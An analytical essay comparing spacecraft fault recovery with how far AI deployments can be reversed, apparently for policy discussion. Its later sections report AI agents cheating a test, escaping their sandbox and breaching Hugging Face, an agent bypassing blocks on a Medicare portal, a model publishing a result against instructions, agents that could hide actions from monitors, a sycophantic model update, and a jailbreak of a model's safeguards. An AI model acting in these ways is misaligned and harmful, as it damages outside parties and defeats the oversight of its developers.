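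Most of the later anomalies gave teams time to respond, because only 36 of the 199 (18%) occurred during a critical phase, such as launch, arrival or landing. But two of the seven craft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, failed on arrival at Mars. Counting anomalies can make a mission look more recoverable than it is, because the few that occur during a landing can do the most damage.

### Faults that tests find and faults that restarts clear

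Testing and recovery work best on different kinds of software fault. A Bohrbug produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, while a Mandelbug has such complex causes that it seems to occur at random. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, point out that Bohrbugs are easy to isolate and remove through testing. Mandelbugs are harder to find, but retrying the failed operation may work.

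*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 520 software faults from 18 JPL and NASA missions. Of these, 61.4% (about 319) were Bohrbugs, which are easily repeatable, and 36.5% (about 190) were Mandelbugs, which are harder to reproduce. If testing had removed every easily repeatable fault, Mandelbugs should have dominated the anomaly reports. Their minority share suggests that many tests never created the conditions that triggered the Bohrbugs, or that teams found some Bohrbugs and left them in place. The counts can't show which explanation is right, and only the second would be evidence that the ability to repair in flight led teams to accept faults.

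Pathfinder's reset fits the description of a Mandelbug because the team could not reproduce it before landing, and restarting cleared it for a while. Spirit's memory shortage was closer to an aging-related bug, a type of Mandelbug whose effects build up as a system runs. Restarting usually clears these too, but it did not clear Spirit's.

Alonso, Grottke and colleagues then studied when the different types of fault caused failures, in *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions* (2012). A second paper, *An empirical investigation of fault repairs and mitigations in space mission system* (2013), looked for links between the type of fault and how teams dealt with it. If teams handled Mandelbugs mainly by restarting and Bohrbugs mainly by patching, a project could concentrate its tests on creating more varied conditions for Bohrbugs, which are repeatable, and on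 proving that restarts work for Mandelbugs.

### The cost of making repair possible

Recovery software itself needs extensive testing. Fitz (2015) reports that NASA's independent verification teams, which check software separately from its developers, usually rate fault management as highly critical. Its design also differs from mission to mission, so a method that worked on one craft may not transfer to the next. NASA held a workshop on fault management after studying cost overruns and delays on five missions, according to *NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop Results*.

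NASA also plans testing and redundancy together. M. R. Jones and colleagues (2019) describe the rules for the Parker Solar Probe. Missions in its risk class normally have backups for every essential spacecraft function, and they compensate for any remaining single point of failure with more reliable parts and dedicated tests. So NASA does trade recoverability against testing, but it decides this part by part.

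Spare hardware built into Curiosity before launch helped it recover from a memory fault in 2013. A JPL lesson, *msl sol 200 anomaly*, concludes that engineers could not have diagnosed the fault without the rover's two-computer design. Losing half the storage did not affect the mission, because designers had given the rover far more than it needed. JPL then added another watchdog, which limits how long the computer can run before restarting.

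JPL aims to keep a fault out of the next craft even when a workaround exists. In its lesson on a defect in a widely used flight computer, JPL writes that operators can work around the problem but that it is "best prevented" in the design.

### James Webb, built without planned servicing

The James Webb Space Telescope is the closest modern contrast to Hubble. NASA launched it on 25 December 2021 to operate about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, roughly four times as far as the Moon. No crew could visit it, and NASA planned no robotic repairs.

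Webb had to travel folded and then open a mirror 6.5 metres wide and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, most of them in the mechanisms that unfolded the telescope. Engineers can't easily add a backup to a latch or a hinge, so there was almost no chance of repairing these parts in flight.

The model predicts more testing in such a case, and Webb received a great deal. Engineers repeatedly opened and folded the sunshield, which tore during practice openings. In 2017 they kept the telescope and its instruments in a giant vacuum chamber in Houston for about 100 days, at temperatures close to those in space, and sent light through the assembled optics. Hubble never had a comparable test. In 2018, after a test with loud noise, engineers found that screws and washers had come loose from the sunshield's covers. They could repair the tears and the loose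 hardware on the ground, but in space a loose screw might have jammed the sunshield.

Even in this campaign, no chamber could hold the full-size open sunshield at its working temperature, so engineers tested a one-third-scale model and relied on calculation for the rest.

In 2009 NASA planned to launch Webb in 2014 at a total cost of about $5 billion, but the final cost was close to $10 billion. The increase is not a measure of what it cost to do without repair, because new technology, poor early planning and manufacturing mistakes all contributed. Hubble and its five servicing visits cost about $4 billion, but that figure is hard to compare with Webb's because it is in dollars of earlier decades and the two telescopes do different work.

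Webb's designers made the telescope adjustable after launch where they could, and tested the other parts most heavily. Each of its 18 mirror segments has motors that can move it and adjust its curve, so controllers could correct by command the kind of error that had required a shuttle flight to Hubble. They spent about three months in 2022 aligning the segments. The team also worked around a fault that August, when a wheel in one instrument showed too much friction. It stopped using the affected mode while it studied the problem, then resumed using the mode in November with a new way of operating the wheel.

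### The value of deciding later

Recoverability also lets a project team postpone decisions until it knows more, a benefit the model leaves out. Joseph Saleh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in papers on satellite servicing in 2002 and 2003. Earlier studies had mostly compared the cost of servicing a satellite with the cost of replacing it. Saleh's group asked how much having a choice was worth to the owner, since needs, technology and markets change during a satellite's life.

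Here is an invented example. A visit to a telescope costs $500 million. When the time comes, there is an even chance that it will be worth $900 million and an even chance that it will be worth $200 million. If the owner commits to the visit before launch, the expected gain is

0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 200 − 500 = $50 million

If the owner can wait, it will pay for the visit only in the better case:

0.5 × (900 − 500) = $200 million

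Being able to wait is therefore worth $150 million. The handrails and standard fittings that make a visit possible are worth buying if they cost less than $200 million, even though half the time nobody will use them.

On this reasoning, a project can have good reasons to make a craft repairable without meaning to test it less. Hubble's later crews brought instruments that did not exist at launch, and Galileo's rewritable software let it use compression methods its designers had not planned to use. But the ability to repair or upgrade a craft is of little use if nobody is prepared to do the work, as NASA's 2004 cancellation of the last visit to Hubble showed.

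### No mission flew both ways

To measure how in-flight repair affects testing, researchers would need two versions of the same project, only one with a spacecraft that controllers could patch after launch, and a record of the tests each team chose to run. Nobody has built such a pair. Spirit and Opportunity were identical, so both had the same recovery features and the same flaw in their file library.

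Comparing testing across missions could easily mislead, because expensive missions can afford both more tests and more backups, and NASA's risk classes link the two. Suppose an expensive mission with good recovery features tests for 40 weeks but would have tested for 50 without them, while a cheap mission with no such features tests for 20. The repairable craft gets twice as much testing, even though the prospect of repair cut its testing by a fifth.

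The anomaly databases do not solve this problem, because they record the faults that appeared, not the tests that teams chose not to run. A more useful record would list each fault a project knew about at launch, why the project accepted it, and whether it expected to fix or survive the fault in flight. Reeves's explanation of the Pathfinder resets contains all of this for one fault, but he wrote it five months after the landing, when he already knew the recovery had worked.

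## Which parts of an AI deployment can be undone?

A spacecraft leaves its makers for good at launch, but an AI developer can keep a model on its own computers and change it at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models in data centres, and customers use them through an app or an API, a connection through which other software sends requests. The developer can therefore roll back a model or setting to an earlier version within hours or days. But deployment is only partly reversible, because the developer cannot take back what the model has already told people or done to other people's computers.

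### What a developer can withdraw

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early framework that borrows methods from cybersecurity teams. It lists five kinds of correction: restricting users, limiting how often they can use a model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting some uses, and shutting the model down. The table groups these by the part of the deployment that the developer changes.

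| Layer | What the developer can do | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Put back an earlier version, or switch the model off | Answers already given, and customers' dependence on it |
| Settings | Change the standing instructions, the length of text the model can handle or the number of requests allowed | Answers already given |
| Filters | Block more kinds of request or answer | Anything that got through earlier |
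| User access | Ban accounts, or admit only an approved list | Whatever those users saved |
| Tool access | Stop the model browsing the web or operating other software | Changes it has already made to other systems |

Developers can combine these. In one example from the framework, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model running for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. Filters for such material should act automatically, because a human reviewer would be too late once the text had reached the user.

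A rollback works only if the earlier model doesn't have the same fault. In another invented case, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer shuts the model down and doesn't replace it with an earlier one until it knows whether the earlier models would do the same.

O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawal to become harder as customers came to depend on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before customers had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to agree on substitutes with safety-critical customers in advance and to include the right to restrict a model in contracts. They also warned that in some fields it might be safer to limit the use of AI from the start than to rely on a substitute.

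A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treats deployment corrections as one of several layers of defence. According to the paper, these corrections need continuous logging and thresholds set in advance, because even strong assessments before release may miss some risks.

### What nobody can recall

The framework excludes models whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy without the developer's filters or permission. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within two weeks someone had posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not remove the copies people had already made. Theft would also put copies beyond a developer's control, and a careless partner could do the same, which is why O'Brien and colleagues wanted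 developers to closely monitor any company that holds their weights.

A model's answers can also be used to train another model. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but this did not affect Alpaca or the examples, which were public.

Disclosed information varies more in whether the harm can be undone. The owner of a stolen password can make the copy useless by changing the password, but nobody can do that with a medical record or the design of a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues therefore separate containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which repairs the cause. Once a pathogen design has circulated widely, containment has failed, though repairing the model can still prevent the next disclosure.

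### GPT-4o, withdrawn in April 2025 and restored in August

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT app, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

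By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. That night OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version first and paying users later on 29 April.

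OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Managers released it despite the testers' concerns. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said that behaviour problems would block future launches. Users received bad advice for several days, and the rollback could not undo anything they had done because of it.

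OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users who relied on GPT-4o protested, some because they had come to treat it as a companion. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to return it to paying subscribers, and it was back within days. The return was easy because OpenAI had kept the old model, but the stored copy would not have helped users if the company had refused to restore it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice.

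### Claude Fable 5, suspended in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing national security. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time without specific details of the national security concern.

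The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that restricting groups of users depends on being able to identify them. A developer that can't identify the people it must quickly exclude may have to exclude everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same, so the technique revealed no capability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. *Redeploying Fable 5* also says that the government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards and considered them extremely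 strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as soon as possible. Mythos 5 had already returned for some US organisations after an approval on 26 June.

Fable 5 came back after nearly three weeks with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests, which go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The product customers got back was therefore slightly different. Users also kept anything they had learned from the model between 9 and 12 June.

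The episode also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the worst class, Anthropic says it would start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

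### Hugging Face, attacked in July 2026

The most serious of these incidents involved models that OpenAI was still testing. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking ability of agents, which are AI models that can operate computers, with some safeguards turned off. The agents ran on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. While looking for a way to cheat the test, they escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets.

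METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not examine how OpenAI responded, so most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026.

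| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
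| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins shutting down the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further version from the same family |

OpenAI had investigated two alerts before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to early signals. It repaired the weaknesses it found on 5 July, but agents then used a different one.

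Stopping the model did not undo its changes, so OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model had found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Withdrawing only the model responsible would have left those keys for others to use.

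According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and advised users to replace theirs. It found no tampering with public models, but agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and one agent had copied part of a private dataset into a public dataset. A company can change a password or delete a public copy, but it cannot reverse the disclosure of private code.

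The investigation also showed that filters can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it ran itself.

### The Medicare portal, entered in June 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as an internal test. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

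The site held statistics, and nobody has reported that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Early reports said three other government bodies might also have been affected, but Marles said the agent's use of their sites appeared normal.

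OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia on 10 September through a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The agency informed Australia's signals intelligence directorate on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" between discovery and notification, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

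Some delay for checking is reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning. Only Services Australia could inspect its server, remove the files and close the gap, and it couldn't start until it knew about the problem. The government has since set up a taskforce, begun a forensic investigation and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

### Where the time went

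| Case | From the start of the problem to its detection | From detection to withdrawal or warning | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 2 days after the release was complete | Hours for a partial fix, about 2 days for the rollback | Advice that users had already received |
| Fable 5 | 3 days from release to the government's order | Almost immediate | What users had learned, and disruption for customers |
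| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day to begin stopping the test, 10 to shut down the last version | Copied code and data |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days before OpenAI told the owner | Information seen, and files left on a server |

A faster off switch would have helped very little in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. METR reports that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert, so even an immediate shutdown at the alert would have come too late. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI noticed nothing for the first 54 of the 84 days before notification.

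The cases also fall partly outside the 2023 framework, which dealt with models available to customers. Agents can reach other people's systems during a test, before there is a deployment to correct.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses a measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

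The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can do all this with a hosted model. If the weights are public, the provider can stop offering them but cannot disable copies that others have downloaded. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a recall order would not have been appropriate for the unreleased model that drove the Hugging Face attack.

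The United States had no recall law for AI when it suspended Fable 5 in 2026, though a 2023 Senate hearing had discussed ways to force dangerous models off the market, as O'Brien and colleagues noted. The government instead used export controls, which worked within hours but were written to control who receives a technology. The order did not specify what Anthropic had to fix.

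## What do recoverable spacecraft imply for decisions to deploy AI?

Engineers can reasonably launch a spacecraft with undiscovered faults if they would probably notice them in flight and be able to correct them. The same reasoning can justify releasing an AI model, but only if the developer would notice a fault in time and could undo most of its effects. A chatbot that gives bad advice comes close to meeting both conditions. An agent working on other people's computers often meets neither, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't repair the copies that others hold.

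### Seven conditions for a repair

The table compares the spacecraft that engineers saved with a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's own computers.

| Condition | Recovered spacecraft | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent command path | Spirit's hardware accepted a command that made the software skip its faulty file system | Better: the developer can cut off the model's computers without its cooperation |
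| Telemetry | A few hundred measurements, sent slowly | More data, but harder to interpret |
| Safe state | Safe mode, typically for about two weeks | Better: the developer can leave the model off indefinitely, unless customers depend on it |
| Testbed | One or two copies, or none for the Voyagers | Better: as many exact copies as the developer can afford to run |
| Time | Days to years, but minutes during a landing | Repairs are faster, but so is the harm |
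| Damage confined to the craft | Almost always | Not if the model can act on outside systems |
| A fault that does not react to repair | Always | Not guaranteed |

AI developers' clearest advantage over spacecraft engineers is that they can make corrections faster. Voyager 1's engineers wait two days for a reply from the spacecraft, while OpenAI needed only hours to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. A correction to a hosted model reaches all its users at about the same time, but those users are also all exposed to the same faults, as Spirit and Opportunity were when they shared a flawed file library.

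The developer can also test the actual model rather than an approximation, although it cannot copy the people and websites that the model will meet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved during limited use inside the company in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that could interrupt the model. When it replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest minor. But the replays were inexact, partly because the model's behaviour varies at random, so a fault that doesn't reappear may still be there. Test results can also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's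 safety reports, warned that a model might behave well in a test and differently in use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Developers can record everything a model writes, but the records help only if they are complete and somebody can interpret them. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even complete records may not reveal the cause of a fault. Voyager's engineers traced the fault in their spacecraft to one chip, but nobody can reliably trace a model's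 bad behaviour to particular weights.

The biggest difference between spacecraft and AI agents is who suffers the damage. A spacecraft failure mainly harms its owners and the scientists who use it, but an AI agent's actions can affect many outsiders. The Straits Times reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 outside organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An agent's action can also be impossible to undo. The long-running model was told to report a result only inside OpenAI, but it also posted the result to a public contest for training small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. The result was a useful training method, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

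Unlike a broken wheel or memory chip, an AI system that pursues a goal may resist a correction that would stop it from reaching that goal.

### Recoverability in three kinds of deployment

For AI, recoverability can be split into two factors:

r = d × u

Here d is the chance of detecting a fault in time and u is the share of the harm that someone can then undo. OpenAI used a similar distinction in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gives priority to severe risks that are "instantaneous" (small d) or "irremediable" (small u).

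The values of d and u below are guesses. The last column uses the earlier testing model, which reduces to t = ln(15 × (1 − r)) / 0.1 with the same invented costs.

| Deployment | d | u | r | Best length of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a hosted chatbot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | About 10 weeks |
| Agent acting on outside systems | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | About 25 weeks |
| Published weights | Any value | Near 0 | Near 0 | About 27 weeks |

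The guesses for agents may be generous. OpenAI took 54 days to notice its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal.

A developer could easily treat an agent like a chatbot, since the same model may power both, and test it for 10 weeks instead of 25. The chance that a serious fault escapes would then be 17.5%. The chance that it escapes and nobody can fix it would be 0.175 × 0.85, or about 15%, compared with about 3% after 25 weeks of testing.

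The table also assumes that a fault would do equal harm in all three cases, which is unlikely. In this model, doubling the harm from a failure adds about seven weeks of testing, while the testing times for an agent and for published weights differ by less than two weeks. Once r is low, the size of the possible harm therefore matters much more than the exact value of r.

A developer may also ignore harm to other people. If half the cost falls on outsiders and the developer ignores that half, it will test for about seven weeks less than it should. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage from AI training if the company could easily pay for it and did, but he sees potentially unlimited damage as very different.

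Developers can raise r by restricting what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now believes frontier models should train without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If the barriers hold, any damage stays on OpenAI's own computers, much as a spacecraft's fault stays on the craft.

### The argument that the decisive case allows one try

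Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that none of this helps with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the case they think matters most. According to Adler's review of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that controlling superintelligence would be like the hardest space missions but harder still, since rocket engineers at least have a precise theory of how to reach their destination.

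Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, anticipates the objection that engineers can patch spacecraft. His example is Viking 1, which a faulty update cut off from Earth. He argues that the lander was always out of reach, and that the radio link made up for the distance only while it worked. He compares the link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. If a fault hits the repair system itself, engineers are in the same position as if they had no repair system.

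Yudkowsky's other example from space is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded as the craft prepared its engine. He argues that NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months.

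Both examples are accurate apart from one detail. Yudkowsky says that Viking's antenna had been pointing at an orbiter, but both Viking orbiters had stopped working by 1980 and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. Because both examples are losses, they show that repair can fail, which is all he claims for them, but not how often it does. Viking 1 had also far outlasted its planned mission when it was lost. A commenter on the essay describes the losses as different failures of control, because Viking's controllers lost their means of correction while Mars Observer's never detected the problem. In the formula above, u was zero for Viking and d was zero for Mars Observer.

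Yudkowsky argues that researchers can safely fail only with AI systems too weak to kill everyone, so they must apply what they learn to stronger systems under different conditions. He compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. If the attempt with superintelligence fails badly enough, nobody will be left to try again. Space engineers have more chances, even with one-shot missions. NASA lost Mars Observer but could send other craft to Mars.

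### How much can people learn from weaker systems?

Comments on the 2026 essay quote three of the researchers who had answered an earlier version of this argument, which Yudkowsky published in 2022. Paul Christiano expected researchers to use experiments and trial and error to learn a lot about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to correct them. Joe Carlsmith pointed out that people still learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe.

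In 2026, Yudkowsky does not deny any of this. He says that France learned from the First World War but still lost to Germany in 1940 because it had not learned enough. One commenter concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and that no one can estimate this from the essay's analogies.

Lessons from earlier spacecraft have both helped and misled engineers. JPL's idea of starting a computer without its file system came from Pathfinder and saved Spirit. The radio design inherited for Huygens misled engineers, because its earlier success discouraged them from checking it closely.

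A commenter on *The rocket alignment problem part 2* accepts the comparison between AI and rockets and asks how much more it would cost to launch and land a much larger rocket successfully the first time, without testing others of similar size. The commenter would consider an extra 10% manageable and a doubling a problem but nowhere near doom, while a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem. The question is useful, but it assumes a careful enough organisation could succeed at some price, and Yudkowsky thinks no organisation using present methods could.

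*How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 OpenAI post, explains why the company relies on learning from use. OpenAI once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early models with far more caution than they seemed to need and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Releasing them in stages, which it calls iterative deployment, also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". It says it may limit a risky model to trusted users, or release only tools the model has developed.

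According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That rule might be tolerable for a hosted chatbot, but a developer that publishes a model's weights might not get that evidence until it can no longer act on it.

The best evidence for OpenAI's approach is its account of the long-running model, because access was limited and staff could stop, repair and restore the model. OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were also part of an internal test, so limiting who uses a model does not protect outsiders the model can reach. OpenAI makes an exception to learning by doing for fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors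 without people. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company says nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on the developer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Organisations would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable at less important work, so they would find many of its faults while the stakes were low. For harms that still occur, they recommend resilience, society's ability to absorb damage and recover. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because this would create single points of failure.

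The Hugging Face attack supports half of their argument. Hugging Face switched to a public-weight model for its investigation, which is the kind of resilience they want. But nobody had decided to trust OpenAI's agents with important work. The agents reached Hugging Face from a test, before slow adoption could expose their faults.

### The value of waiting

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when later information might show that it was worth more untouched. They showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count the lost chance to decide later as a drawback of development. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that someone who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages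 will choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose that releasing a model's weights has an 80% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 300. The average result is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

A developer looking only at the average would release the weights. A trial of a few months might show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the possible gain to 90. The developer would then release the weights only if the trial pointed to the good outcome, and the average result would be 0.8 × 90 = 72.

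Waiting helps only if the trial can expose a bad model. If the trial revealed nothing and the developer then released the weights anyway, the average result would fall to 72 − 60 = 12. But a trial that never raises a false alarm is worth running if it has at least a 13% chance of exposing a bad model, because 12 + 60 × 0.13 is about 20.

The trial adds much less if the developer can undo most of the harm. With an r of 0.81, as for the chatbot, the expected loss falls from 60 to about 11. Releasing the model at once is then worth about 69, and even a perfect trial raises that only to 72.

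OpenAI waited in this way in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by reward). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used smaller runs in the meantime to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Whether this was worth the delay depends on how much developers can learn about a large run from small ones, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

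### Safety cases before training continues

The Hugging Face attack began before any release, so a check at release would have come too late. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

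Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble features that saved spacecraft. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists records that agents cannot alter and a live monitor that, like onboard fault protection, can pause a training run automatically. Mowshowitz's summary adds the ability to roll back, as well as approval by senior leaders and written dissent before a run. Written dissent might have alerted NASA to the doubts of Perkin-Elmer's staff about Hubble's mirror. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or by customers. Mowshowitz called them a good list but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

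OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month after an agent gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines and said it was still working on a framework. By then, according to The Straits Times, it had blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents had found. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. It said these requirements were slowing its releases.

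Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to control the speed of AI development. In the version he discusses, outside auditors could make a company halt until it had answered their concerns. If the check applies only to dangerous models, he argues, it resembles driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Stolen research could also cause harm without any deployment. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous models on weak arguments.

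Westover's second objection is more serious. OpenAI's earlier check partly answers the first, but a safety case is only as reliable as its evidence. NASA could argue in detail that Mars Observer's engine would work, and it was wrong. A developer could still use the process of making a safety case to identify claims it can't support, then restrict the model's access or delay deployment.

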